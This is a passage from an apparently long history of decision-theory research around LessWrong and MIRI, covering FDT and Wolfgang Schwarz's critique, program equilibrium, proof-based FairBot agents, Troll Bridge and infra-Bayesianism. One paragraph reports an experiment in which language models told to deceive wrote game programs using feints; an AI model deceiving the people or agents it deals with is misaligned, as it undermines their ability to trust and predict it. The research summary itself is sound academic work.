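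MIRI had approached philosophers more directly two months earlier, by funding a workshop at Newnham College, Cambridge. In *Self Prediction in Decision Theory and AI* (2015), the philosopher Arif Ahmed announced that the workshop would be about agents that can predict their own decisions while making them. The same ability makes it hard for a proof-searching agent to choose between $5 and $10. The speakers included James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT, and Huw Price, who like Ahmed has defended EDT, along with Alan Hájek, Jenann Ismael and Katie Steele. Slepnev probably gave his Cambridge talk on logical counterfactuals at this workshop.

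### FDT and its referee

Two papers followed in 2017. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein, later appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy*. The other, by Yudkowsky and Soares, sets out FDT at length. Both keep UDT's central idea that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its algorithm wherever the algorithm matters, but neither relies on proof search to work out the consequences. Readers therefore need no provability logic, and FDT can use probabilities, which modal UDT can't. Without proof search, though, FDT needs another account of what would follow from each output, and Yudkowsky and Soares left this as their main open question.

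The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the longer paper for a journal and recommended major revisions. The editors rejected the paper, which had already gone through one round of revision. Schwarz published his main objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018).

The most serious objection concerns the open question of how FDT's suppositions work. When mathematicians suppose something false, as in a proof by contradiction, they accept whatever follows from it. If FDT's suppositions work the same way, everything follows from the false supposition that FDT recommends taking both boxes, including that the second box is empty and that it contains a million.

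This is the problem of spurious counterfactuals, which people on LessWrong had been working on since 2010. Schwarz remarks in passing that the difference between mathematical truth and provability won't help. That is fair for FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares presented it, but the difference does help proof-based agents. It is why Slepnev's oracle agent finds only one payoff for each action in Newcomb's problem. This defence has limits, since Fallenstein had found a case where modal UDT proves the wrong payoff. Still, Yudkowsky and Soares gave up the best available answer to their referee when they dropped the proofs.

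Schwarz also doubted that an FDT agent's beliefs would still be probabilities. While supposing that an algorithm gives a different output, the agent presumably stays certain of the axioms of arithmetic. Those axioms imply that the algorithm does not give that output, and classical probability theory requires anyone who is certain of some statements to be certain of what they imply. Yudkowsky and Soares had claimed that they could easily adapt a theorem of Joyce's, which derives the rule of maximizing expected utility from simpler rules about preference, but the theorem assumes that suppositions keep beliefs coherent. Logical induction had relaxed this kind of coherence in 2016, but only for statements that nobody has refuted yet. It is also unclear what FDT holds fixed. If supposing a different output in one problem also changes the outputs in others, FDT might recommend an act because of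 the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

Other objections concern FDT's advice. In one case, a blackmailer who predicts people extremely well demands $1 to keep quiet about something that would ruin the victim. Schwarz argues that FDT recommends refusing because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed, and that this is irrelevant once the demand has arrived. But FDT's advice depends on how often the blackmailer is wrong and how much ruin would cost. Suppose the blackmailer approaches only people it expects to pay, and is wrong about 1% of payers and 1% of refusers. Payers then lose 99 cents on average, and refusers lose 1% of the cost of ruin, so refusing is better on average only if ruin costs less than $99. Schwarz and FDT therefore disagree only when the blackmailer's mistakes are rare enough to make refusing better on average.

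In another of Schwarz's cases, a person knows that having children would make them miserable, but believes their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, they would probably not exist, and they would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having children, and people who follow it have worse lives than people who follow CDT. The benefit here doesn't come from the person's own disposition, so FDT is harder to defend as a policy the person would have wanted to adopt.

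Yudkowsky and Soares claimed that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT on every fair problem. Schwarz saw no definition of "fair" that would make this true without assuming FDT's own standard. Defenders of CDT can say that Newcomb's problem is itself unfair, since the payoff depends partly on a box's contents, which the player can't affect. Under Fallenstein's exact definition from IAFF, Newcomb's problem is fair when the predictor runs the agent's code, so using that definition would have made the claim more precise but not more persuasive to a defender of CDT.

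Schwarz proposed that designers instead keep CDT and change what their agents want, so that the agents resist blackmail and cooperate with their copies. An agent that cares about its twin's prison sentence will stay silent, and a vengeful one will refuse to pay a blackmailer. Such an agent still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thought people practically never face situations like that. Software might face them more often. Soares and Fallenstein had given the example of an AI system in a prisoner's dilemma with its programmers, who know its inner workings and can predict it with 90% accuracy.

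In January 2019 a commenter called artifax replied to Schwarz that if predictors are perfect, nearly all the cases where FDT does worse are impossible, because nobody who would refuse to give in to blackmail is ever blackmailed. If predictors are imperfect, artifax argued, those cases are possible but rarer than the ones where FDT does better. Schwarz answered that the cases were meant to involve imperfect predictors, and agreed that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. But Schwarz preferred to compare the theories across a range of problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them, and admitted having no proof that this was the better test.

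The LessWrong user dxu argued that someone facing blackmail might be only a counterfactual version of themselves, and that their decision to pay or refuse determines whether they are real. Schwarz was sure of being real, and found no argument in dxu's reply that counterfactual behaviour should matter to a rational choice. Schwarz had conceded from the start that neither side could prove its judgement from neutral premises, and neither did so in these exchanges.

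### Ideas that philosophers already had

Schwarz also complained that the paper didn't mention similar theories by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier. The philosopher Hilary Greaves said in a podcast interview that supporters of timless, updateless and functional decision theory hadn't written up their theories as precisely as CDT and EDT, so she couldn't tell whether they were real competitors or "just some intriguing ideas" that might one day lead to one.

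In 2024 Dai wrote of finding it curious that academics had neither taken up these ideas nor reinvented them, and asked how big academia's blind spots were. Sylvester Kollin, who knew the academic literature well, replied with a list of possible precursors:

- **Resolute choice** (Edward McClennen, 1990), in which an agent makes a plan and later carries it out, so that its preferences among plans don't change along the way.
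- **Cohesive decision theory** (Christopher Meacham, 2010), in which an agent follows the plan that was best by its starting beliefs. Kollin saw this as an updateless version of CDT or EDT, depending on how one calculates "best".
- **Wolfgang Spohn's version of CDT** (2012), which Kollin thought similar to the part of UDT that concerns algorithms. In Kollin's view, combining it with Meacham's theory gives roughly UDT or FDT.

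Resolute choice has its own section in a standard encyclopedia article on dynamic choice. Another commenter suggested that academics might ask how big LessWrong's blind spots were. Dai answered that philosophers had published the components separately but had never combined them. *Cheating Death in Damascus* cites Meacham and Spohn, and Dai reasoned that its authors would have mentioned any closer match they had found. Dai seems to be right on one point, since Meacham's theory has no notion of an agent as an algorithm that may run in several places.

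Dai accepted the complaint about rigour and said that nobody had found a rigorous version of UDT without serious open problems. (Modal UDT is rigorous but has one such problem, Fallenstein's counterexample.) Dai also disliked writing academic papers, and by then saw UDT more as a promising direction than as a good theory. People on LessWrong had been excited at first and then increasingly puzzled, and Dai had expected at least some academics to react the same way.

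Kollin doubted that they should, because philosophers had many other questions to work on and Kollin had seen no good argument that paying in counterfactual mugging is rational. Kollin also thought that discussions on LessWrong often mixed up three questions: whether being updateless is rational, whether people should build updateless AI systems, and whether advanced AI systems will make themselves updateless. Dai was unsure about the first but more confident that people should build AI systems that pay. The difference between the first two questions explains much of the disagreement with philosophers. The programmers and mathematicians on LessWrong were mostly asking which algorithm to write. Schwarz allowed that an engineer might have reason to choose FDT for a selfish agent, but denied that this made FDT's advice rational.

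### Program equilibrium before and after Löb

Since the 1980s, game theorists had been asking which program a player should write. Preston McAfee in 1984, J. V. Howard in 1988, Ariel Rubinstein in 1998 and Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004 all described a program, later called CliqueBot, that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Tennenholtz also introduced the term *program equilibrium* for a pair of programs where neither player can gain by switching to another. Two CliqueBots are an example, because each player gets 2, and a player who switches faces defection and gets at most 1.

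Rubinstein and Tennenholtz proved a much more general result, a *folk theorem*. For two players, it covers almost any achievable pair of average payoffs in which each player gets more than the opponent could hold them to. Each player submits a program that plays its part in the agreed arrangement if the other program is the expected one, and otherwise punishes. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, one player might always cooperate while the other defects a quarter of the time. Their average payoffs are then 1.5 and 2.25, and both prefer this to the 1 they could be held to. The theorem shows that commitment through code makes many arrangements possible, but it doesn't determine which one the players will choose.

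Cooperation by proof added robustness, since two FairBots cooperate no matter how differently they are written. In 2013 Wiebe van der Hoek, Cees Witteveen and Michael Wooldridge also used logic, in a version of program equilibrium where programs reason about each other. The paper by Barasz and colleagues was new in using Löb's theorem and provability logic.

Critch's version with limited proof length did best by academic standards. It appeared in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* under a title that described the result as a cooperation criterion for "open-source game theory", a name that many later papers use for the whole subject. Logicians could value the paper as a generalization of Löb's theorem, and game theorists as a result about equilibrium, without accepting UDT. The forum posts behind it were less visible. Caspar Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program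 Equilibria* credits the idea of FairBot to "unpublished work by Slepnev", although Slepnev's programs had been on a public website since 2010.

### Simulation instead of proof

In 2019 Oesterheld published ε-grounded FairBot, a program that achieves robust cooperation without any logic. It cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program against ε-grounded FairBot and copies the opponent's move.

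Two such programs would run forever if they only simulated each other. Here, each simulation has a chance ε of ending the chain by cooperating, and every program further up then copies that move. The chain always ends in cooperation, after ten steps on average if ε = 0.1. A player who switches to DefectBot gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 2ε, so with these payoffs switching brings no gain as long as ε is at most 0.5. However, DefectBot exploits the program with probability ε, while it never exploits the proof-based FairBot.

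In a 2022 note, Oesterheld asks whether programs with such different methods cooperate with one another. The analysis of the match between the two FairBots again uses Löb's theorem, applied to the sentence "the simulating FairBot cooperates".

1. If P is provable, the proof-based FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.
2. If the proof-based FairBot cooperates, so does the simulating one, because it either cooperates outright or copies that move.
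3. So PA proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem PA proves P, and both programs cooperate.

The note also covers a program that Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell had introduced earlier that year. It cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Slepnev's agent, which says yes if it can prove that saying yes leads to chocolate, uses the same formula, with chocolate in place of the opponent's cooperation. Against the simulating FairBot, the program doesn't need Löb's theorem, since the statement follows directly from FairBot's code.

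The simulating FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so it fails PrudentBot's test, which requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot. If PrudentBot instead accepts a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least 1 − ε, the two cooperate. With this small change, any two of these four programs are in equilibrium and cooperate, while CliqueBot cooperates with none of them. This is good evidence that the programs don't depend on a shared trick, although all the proof-based ones here use PA, and PrudentBots that use different formal systems can still fail to cooperate.

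### Logics without Löb's theorem

The papers from 2024 onwards all cite Barasz and colleagues, but some use very little of the result. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, treats Löb's theorem as a danger. Philosophers and game theorists often use modal logics in which □ means "the agent knows" instead of "is provable". Many of these logics assume that whatever an agent knows is true (□P → P), and that the agent knows what they know (□P → □□P). If such an agent can also form sentences about their own knowledge like the one in the proof of Löb's theorem, the proof applies to their knowledge too. The proof assumes □P → P, which these logics accept for every P, so the agent "knows" everything, including contradictions.

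Ahrenbach keeps the assumption that knowledge is true but drops the assumption that people who know something also know that they know it. He replaces it with the assumption that an agent believes something only if their beliefs are compatible with their knowing it. Ahrenbach argues that game theorists can't simply ban self-reference, because they use it to define common knowledge, which includes everyone's knowing that it holds. The example is unconvincing because logicians routinely add common knowledge to the standard logics without contradiction. The sentences that cause trouble have the form "if I know this sentence, then P", and the definition of common knowledge doesn't produce any of these.

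Ahrenbach cites Barasz and colleagues as an example of the opposite choice. Their agents keep Löb's theorem, do without the assumption that everything provable is true, and cooperate as a result. Ahrenbach leaves open whether agents with the new logics would cooperate. The usual argument for FairBot's cooperation doesn't work for them, because it needs the step from "P is provable" to "it is provable that P is provable", and the new logics drop the counterpart of that step.

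### Programs that learn or write code

The 2014 agents are short formulas, while most AI systems are now neural networks with many parameters. In *Parametric Open Source Games*, Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026) replace programs with numbers that the players can adjust by learning. In their simplest model, player 1 chooses a number θ₁ and player 2 chooses θ₂. Player 1's probability of cooperating rises with θ₁ + γθ₂, and player 2's rises with θ₂ + γθ₁, where γ measures how strongly each player responds to the other's number.

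With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 whatever the opponent does, and the opponent's cooperation raises it by 2. When both players' θ values are near zero, a small increase in θ₁ raises player 2's chance of cooperating by γ times as much as player 1's. The increase raises player 1's expected payoff if 2γ is greater than 1, so selfish learning moves towards cooperation when γ is above 0.5 and towards defection when it is below. Todorov and colleagues derive a general formula for this threshold and confirm it in simulations of four games.

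They take from the 2014 paper only the idea that behaviour can depend on the opponent's inner workings. FairBot checks that its opponent will cooperate, whereas in their model the designer builds in the response. When neural versions of the players had to learn how strongly to respond, they reliably reached cooperation only if they started above the threshold.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can predict a program's behaviour from its code. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the telltale class names removed, and 84% with nearly every name scrambled. FairBot answers a similar question by proof, and its guarantee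 against exploitation depends on never predicting cooperation from an opponent that defects. A program that relied on such a model's predictions would lack this guarantee, though it could handle ordinary code that no practical proof search could.

In a second experiment, models wrote programs for repeated games and could read the opponent's previous program before rewriting their own. Only models told to deceive where useful wrote programs that used feints, but they didn't do much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner mention proof-searching programs only as earlier work.

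Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, had a language model read the opponent's code, write a program in response and improve it using test results. They explain FairBot and Löb's theorem as background, then replace proof with the model's own reading of the code. The method quickly found the best outcome in three simple games, but was unstable in a harder one about collecting food. Both players receive the same payoff in the simple games, so neither is tempted to defect, and the experiments don't test the problem that FairBot solves. Lin and colleagues also write that the Löbian argument establishes a folk theorem for program games. This claim is too strong because, as Oesterheld points out in his note, none of the robust approaches is enough to prove Tennenholtz's theorem for every number of players.

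### Machine-checked proofs and proof length

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to the 2014 work and uses its methods directly. It presents the theory of agents with limits on proof length in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. AI agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines in about two months. In a separate project, Berns (2026) had already written the theory of the original modal agents, which have no limit on proof length, in Lean.

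Duclaux and colleagues also determined what happens when CupodBot plays FairBot with the same limit on proof length, a problem that Critch, Dennis and Russell had left open. CupodBot is FairBot with the two moves swapped, so it defects if it finds a short enough proof that its opponent defects and otherwise cooperates.

1. FairBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot looks for a proof that FairBot defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns a proof of either statement into an equally long proof of the other, so both searches succeed or both fail.
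2. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though FairBot had found a proof that it cooperates. A sound system has no such proof.
3. So both searches fail, FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

The argument needs a proof system that treats the two moves exactly alike. Duclaux and colleagues ensured this with an axiom stating that one move stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which is which. If statements about one move had longer proofs than statements about the other, the first step of the argument could fail.

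Some matches remain unresolved because one program would have to prove that another's search fails. Suppose FairBot's opponent cooperates unless it can prove that it is facing CupodBot. The opponent finds no such proof and cooperates, but to confirm this, FairBot must prove that no such proof exists within the length limit k. If FairBot's proof also fit within k, the proof system could prove, in about k symbols, that it contains no contradiction of about that length, and nobody knows whether it can. PrudentBot avoided a similar difficulty in 2014 by using PA+1 for the test, but these programs have only one proof system and can only search for longer proofs.

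It is also still unclear how long FairBot's own search has to be, since Critch's theorem gives no figure. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, asks for an explicit number in one standard proof system, and suggests starting with a weak system and using a computer to find the smallest limit at which two given programs cooperate. Levine also uses FairBot's cooperation with itself, which he calls a "deeply surprising" theorem, to recruit mathematicians to the field.

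## 2019 to 2026: later results and rediscoveries

By the time the Alignment Forum opened, most of the people who had worked on provability were using logical inductors instead. A comment on *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* calls modal combat, the study of matches between modal agents, "increasingly deprecated" by comparison. Proof-based agents were still good test cases. In 2019 Demski used one to argue against the idea behind the approach, that "would lead to" can mean "provably implies".

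### Troll Bridge

In 2017 Demski sketched a problem in which a troll blows up a bridge if an agent crosses it while exploring. Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) gives a purely logical version and credits the results to Eisenstat. In this version the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. PA is consistent, so the bridge is safe. A safe crossing pays 10, an explosion pays −10, and staying off the bridge pays 0.

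The agent is much like modal UDT. It looks for the action with the highest provable payoff, considers crossing first, and stays off the bridge by default. Let B be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose that PA proves B and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing pays at least 0. So PA proves two different payoffs for crossing, and therefore proves that the agent doesn't cross.
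3. PA can then prove anything about what crossing would pay, including that it pays 10. The agent crosses if there is a proof of this, so PA also proves that the agent crosses.
4. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if PA proves B, then B is true. PA can follow this reasoning, and by Löb's theorem it proves B.

The agent finds the proof of B and doesn't cross. (A reader noticed that Demski's first write-up applies Löb's theorem inside the assumption that the agent crosses, which isn't valid in general. The order above avoids this, as do Demski's other versions of the argument.)

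The chain of worlds gives the same result. At world 0, where PA is inconsistent, every boxed statement is true, so the agent crosses and the bridge blows up. At all higher worlds, the agent stays off the bridge. B therefore holds at every world, and PA proves it. Fallenstein's 2015 counterexample to modal UDT works the same way, since all the evidence about an action also comes from a world where PA is inconsistent.

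Demski objected to the agent's reason for refusing to cross. The agent ought to be unsure what would happen if it crossed, but it is certain that the bridge would blow up, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. He didn't object to the refusal itself, because an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that its own proof system is consistent, so it can't prove that the bridge is safe.

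An agent that uses probabilities also does the wrong thing. Suppose it follows EDT, gives probability 0 to anything PA refutes, and has a chicken rule that makes it take any action with probability 0. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of that rule. By nearly the same argument, the agent becomes certain that crossing ends in an explosion. It stays off the bridge even if the explosion would lose it only a millionth of a point and a safe crossing would gain it 10. Demski argues that an agent based on a logical inductor can fail even more frustratingly, because it may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops.

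Demski traced the fault to how proof-based agents, like EDT agents, evaluate an action. They add the action to what they already know and work out what follows. That is the right way to treat news about someone else, and an outsider who saw this agent start to cross would be right to infer that PA is inconsistent and to expect an explosion. One commenter argued that the agent shouldn't reason this way about itself while it is still deciding. If so, a stronger proof system or a better search order won't help.

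Dropping the chicken rule doesn't help either, because spurious proofs can then rule out good actions. But if the rule is kept, the agent crosses in the case where its logic has failed, and the agent judges crossing by that case. Demski called this a "fascinating catch-22".

### The case for staying off the bridge

The main reply was that the agent is reasoning sensibly. If it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which amounts to proving its own consistency. Only an inconsistent system can do that, so the bridge would blow up and the agent should not cross.

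Demski answered with an example from chess. A player sees a way to sacrifice the queen and force checkmate in four moves. But the player reasons that only bad players put their queen in danger, that a bad player would bungle the checkmate, and that the sacrifice would therefore fail. The commenter replied that this caution is sensible for someone who does play badly on some days. Demski accepted that, but thought it was circular to call a move bad *only* because making it would show that the player is bad.

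Demski conceded that the original agent might be more like the cautious player, and thought the main disagreement was whether an agent can reasonably think it controls the consistency of PA. Some defenders of proof-based decision theory say it can, and that the problem is unfair. This reply seems good enough for an agent that acts only on certainty, but it doesn't help the probabilistic agent, which could treat crossing as a calculated risk but instead gives up a likely gain of 10 to avoid a tiny loss.

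Demski returned to the problem in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021). Eisenstat had used Troll Bridge to argue for CDT in a broad sense, meaning any theory that evaluates actions with counterfactuals instead of conditionals. Such an agent can prove B and still expect crossing to go well, so it may cross for a good reason, and the Löbian argument fails. Demski had resisted this because nobody could say which counterfactuals were correct. Eisenstat thought a theory of counterfactuals could leave that open and only require them to be coherent, as probability theory does with starting beliefs. One requirement might be that if the agent takes an action, the counterfactual prediction about that action must come true.

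But Demski also argued that if an agent's counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones, someone can offer it a set of bets on which it is certain to lose money. Eisenstat came to agree. Demski therefore wanted the two kinds of expectation to match in every real situation, without the agent computing one from the other. At Troll Bridge, both expectations for crossing might be 10. In the imagined case where PA has proved B, only the conditional expectation falls, so the agent crosses anyway and gets 10. That blocks the proof of B, so the two expectations never differ in reality. Demski had felt for about a year that the problem of counterfactuals was "mostly settled", but hadn't yet constructed a theory that works this way.

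### Two old ideas return

In 2023 a LessWrong user posted a new solution to spurious counterfactuals. For each option, the agent searches through proofs in order of length until it finds one that shows the option's payoff. If it first finds a proof that it won't take the option, it takes that option immediately. If this doesn't happen for any option, it chooses the one with the highest payoff. The only other solution the user knew of was to act at random with a small probability.

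Nesov commented that this was the chicken rule, which dated from 2011. He added that agents written in provability logic don't need it as a separate rule, and that a version of Löb's theorem for short proofs makes the halting oracle unnecessary. The user noted this at the top of the post but left the rest up because of its presentation. The post includes a version for humans, "highly functional decision theory", in which anyone who concludes that they definitely wouldn't jump into the lake must jump in immediately.

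The post's agent did improve on Slepnev's in one way, since it needs neither an arbitrary limit on proof length nor an oracle. If PA can prove a payoff for the option, the agent finds one and stops. Suppose the shortest such proof has length n. If PA is consistent, it has no proof of length n or less that the agent won't take the option, because the agent would find that proof and take the option, which would make PA inconsistent. So the agent can't have derived the payoff by first ruling out the option. The user acknowledged that the agent could still accept a spurious proof of another kind if it was short enough. Troll Bridge had begun as a counterexample to counterfactuals based on proof length, so the main objection to such methods was also several years old.

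*A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* starts from the choice between $5 and $10 in Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency*. Its agent constructs a copy of itself that gives a fixed answer in the present situation and otherwise behaves as before, then proves how much that copy would get. A copy that takes the $5 gets $5, and one that takes the $10 gets $10. Because these proofs are about programs with constant answers, Löb's theorem causes no trouble, and it doesn't matter which proofs the agent finds first.

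The post explains well why agents shouldn't treat their own actions as evidence. A sensible professor who imagines having slashed the tyres of their own car will assume they had an excellent reason, perhaps that they desperately needed an excuse to miss something, but that assumption gives them no reason to slash the tyres now.

The post's author was "unable to find others discussing it" and didn't know whether the problem was still open. A commenter agreed that the method works here but called it "basically CDT", since CDT also evaluates an action by fixing the agent's output. The method is much the same as the substitution a reader suggested to Slepnev in August 2010. Nesov's objection in *Controlling Constant Programs*, about predictors that run a differently written program, still applies.

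The author later noticed a related problem. Suppose the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a program that cooperates only if doing so makes the other player cooperate. In the agent's calculations, this opponent always faces a copy whose answer is fixed, so cooperating can't change what the copy does. The opponent therefore defects in every case, and the agent defects too.

Both authors were writing on the site where the earlier answers had appeared, but those answers were in posts about halting oracles and constant programs, while newcomers were looking for "spurious counterfactuals". LessWrong's entry *Spurious Counterfactuals* explains the problem and describes avoiding it as a goal of *Embedded Agency*, which makes it sound as if the work had not yet begun. A chance comment helped each author where searching had not. The 2023 author learned about the chicken rule because one of its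 inventors still read the site, and the other got a "sanity check" from someone who wasn't sure what the people involved at the time now thought. Two cases can't show how often people missed the earlier work, since those who find it easily don't write posts about it.

### FairBot without Löb's theorem

Some people continued to work on cooperation by proof. Critch's *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023) relies on a lemma by James Payor:

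> If PA proves □(□P → P) → P, then PA proves P.

The proof is short. As before, every line is something PA proves.

1. P → (□P → P), a tautology.
2. □P → □(□P → P), from line 1 by D1 and D2.
3. □P → P, from line 2 and the assumption.
4. □(□P → P), from line 3 by D1.
5. P, from line 4 and the assumption.

Unlike the proof of Löb's theorem, this proof needs neither D3 nor a self-referential sentence. Critch used the lemma to get whole groups to cooperate. Let E be the statement that everyone in the group cooperates, and let each member cooperate if PA proves □E → E. By Payor's lemma, PA proves E. Critch estimated that such proofs are about a third as long as those that use Löb's theorem.

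Payor (2023), in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, followed with five related methods. A commenter on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation* explained the appeal of avoiding Löb's theorem. Agents in a Löbian proof cooperate because the proof is self-fulfilling, but the commenter wanted them to see that mutual cooperation was possible and then choose it.

In March 2026, *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* applied the idea to a single player. Its "Payorian FairBot" cooperates if PA proves "if my cooperation is provable, my opponent cooperates". The author checked matches with Kripke frames, which are diagrams of possible worlds. The chain of worlds is a special case. Showing that two Payorian FairBots cooperate required looking two worlds deep, compared with four for the original FairBot. In July the author posted a sequel, *My "Payorian FairBot" was just the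 original FairBot*, which concluded that the two programs were the same.

This follows from the chain of worlds, where both programs cooperate as long as the opponent has cooperated at every lower world. At the first world where the opponent defects, the Payorian FairBot's cooperation still counts as provable, so its condition is false there. Both programs defect from the next world upwards.

*Is there only one FairBot?* notes that Slepnev's 2010 test is also equivalent, as readers had shown in 2013. The paper's new question is whether a modal agent that looks only at how its opponent treats it must be equivalent to FairBot if it can't be exploited and cooperates with itself.

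A commenter working with the AI model Claude found that the answer is yes for formulas without nested boxes but no in general. The counterexample is an agent that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot but defects against this agent, because PA+1 can't prove that the agent defects against DefectBot.

Others tried to improve on PrudentBot, whose test against DefectBot had looked arbitrary. In the comments on the March post, the author suggested a version that runs two tests. The first is whether the opponent cooperates if the agent's cooperation is provable, and the second is whether the opponent defects if the agent's defection is provable. This version fails against FairBot. In a world where PA is inconsistent, the agent's defection is provable and FairBot cooperates anyway, so the second test fails and both defect. The author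 said this gave some intuition for why the original PrudentBot uses PA+1.

*Yet More Modal Combat* describes an agent that cooperates if a strong proof system can prove that its opponent cooperates but a weak one can't. It defects against CooperateBot because even the weak system can prove that CooperateBot cooperates. A commenter objected that the agent will cooperate with a FairBot only if the FairBot's own proof system can prove that the weak system is consistent.

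Arguments like these are easy to get wrong, and people are now checking them by machine. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026) covers nine programs in Lean, with handwritten proofs of the outcomes of all 45 pairings. An AI system then proved 40 of the 45 outcomes again without help. The larger project by Duclaux and colleagues includes Lean theorems showing which open question the outcome of each unresolved match depends on.

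### Infra-Bayesianism and haggling

A Bayesian agent assumes that one of its hypotheses describes the world exactly. That assumption fails if the world contains a predictor that models the agent, because the agent would need a complete model of something that is modelling it. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher associated with MIRI, developed *infra-Bayesianism* with Alex Appel to deal with such cases. Kosoy explained it on the podcast AXRP.

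In this framework, each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. Suppose the world is an endless sequence of bits. One hypothesis might be that every second bit is 0, with no claim about the others, which may follow no computable pattern. The agent learns which hypotheses hold and looks for behaviour that guarantees a good expected payoff whatever happens in the rest of the world.

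Kosoy said that this solves Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and a large class of similar problems, and that UDT had no formal definition before it. Modal UDT already had an exact definition, but it can't learn or use probabilities. Kosoy's claim about UDT is fair if it refers to a general theory for agents that learn.

In 2023, Kosoy replied to Dai's list of open problems in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* by describing unpublished work on how such agents bargain, which she called "infra-Bayesian haggling". Each agent starts by trying for its best possible payoff and gradually lowers its demands. When a group of agents can guarantee what all its members demand, the group fixes its strategy and the others keep bargaining. In a prisoner's dilemma, two very similar agents cooperate, but both may defect if one lowers its demands much more slowly than the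 other. Kosoy first wrote that these agents always reach an efficient outcome, in which no agent can do better without another doing worse, but she withdrew this claim during the discussion.

Kosoy compared the process to modal UDT, which also starts from the best outcome and works down. It more closely resembles the "escalating" version of modal UDT, in which the strength of the proof system measures how long the agent has been thinking. The rate at which that strength increases corresponds to how quickly a haggling agent lowers its demands.

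Haggling doesn't remove Slepnev's earlier doubt that any single algorithm could settle every game, because the result depends on the agents' starting beliefs. Kosoy used the game of chicken to argue that this is unavoidable. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Any sane agent swerves for a rock that always goes straight. Two copies of an ideal agent would have to share the advantage equally, so the rock does better against an ideal agent than a second ideal agent would.

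Dai said an arbitrary choice of starting beliefs would be "pretty unsatisfying". In Dai's experience, approaches that looked close to a solution usually ran into new problems, and Dai still thought UDT might have been a wrong turn. Kosoy thought later progress had largely justified the intuition behind UDT, even if none of the old formal versions was right.

### Updatelessness with logical inductors

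Demski and Martín Soto stayed closer to the earlier work. In Demski's 2017 policy selection, an early stage of a logical inductor chose the agent's policy. In 2023 Soto told Dai that he and Demski had spent a few months building a general framework for such agents. They had already run into some of the problems on Dai's list, including commitment races, in which each agent gains by committing before thinking about what the others will do.

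In February 2024 Soto argued that being updateless doesn't solve most of these problems. An agent that lets its actions depend on a piece of information can respond well to it, but other agents may be able to exploit the dependence. The agent has to decide in advance which dependences to allow, using only its early beliefs. Agents with different early beliefs may then choose policies that clash.

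Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant of anything, because it reacts to new information as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said the difficulty was deciding what the past self should want. This is the old problem of choosing the early stage in policy selection, complicated by the presence of other agents. Soto's point is hard to dismiss for agents based on logical inductors, because their early beliefs are little better than guesses.

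In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport returned to the subject of MIRI's first workshop in 2012, whether an agent can trust a successor that reasons as it does. Löb's theorem had been a serious obstacle for agents that act on proofs. Stuart Armstrong had pointed out that it doesn't stop agents that reason with probabilities, but he hadn't shown that such agents would keep their properties over time. Demski and colleagues sketched conditions under which agents using any of several versions of UDT would do so.

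## Why the work lost momentum

### When the activity fell

Any explanation has to fit the dates, and these depend on what one counts. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists 24 posts that Dai published on LessWrong in 2009. Judging by titles and summaries, seven of them are about decision theory. For the next four years the figures are one of 13, none of 17, two of 18 and none of five. Dai therefore almost stopped posting about the subject after February 2010, while still posting often about other things. (The count leaves out Dai's messages to the private mailing list.)

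Slepnev revived that list in spring 2011 after one of its quiet months, but it was dormant by May 2014. That month, *Announcing a google group for technical discussion of FAI* introduced a new group for technical work on safe AI. Its founder had never heard of the older list, and gave the lack of technical discussion on LessWrong as one reason for starting the group.

But LessWrong as a whole was shrinking. Charts in *[Meta] The Decline of Discussion*, from 2014, show the number of posts falling from 2011 onwards. A commenter explained that the best-known writers had moved to their own blogs and social media, or had met in person and no longer needed the site. So the drop in LessWrong posts about decision theory doesn't show that people lost interest in that subject in particular.

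The seventh workshop in MIRI's series on logic, probability and reflection took place in May 2014, 18 months after the first. According to MIRI's list, the ninth did not take place until November 2016, and it lasted three days, while most of the earlier ones had lasted about a week.

| Trace | Busy period | Later |
|---|---|---|
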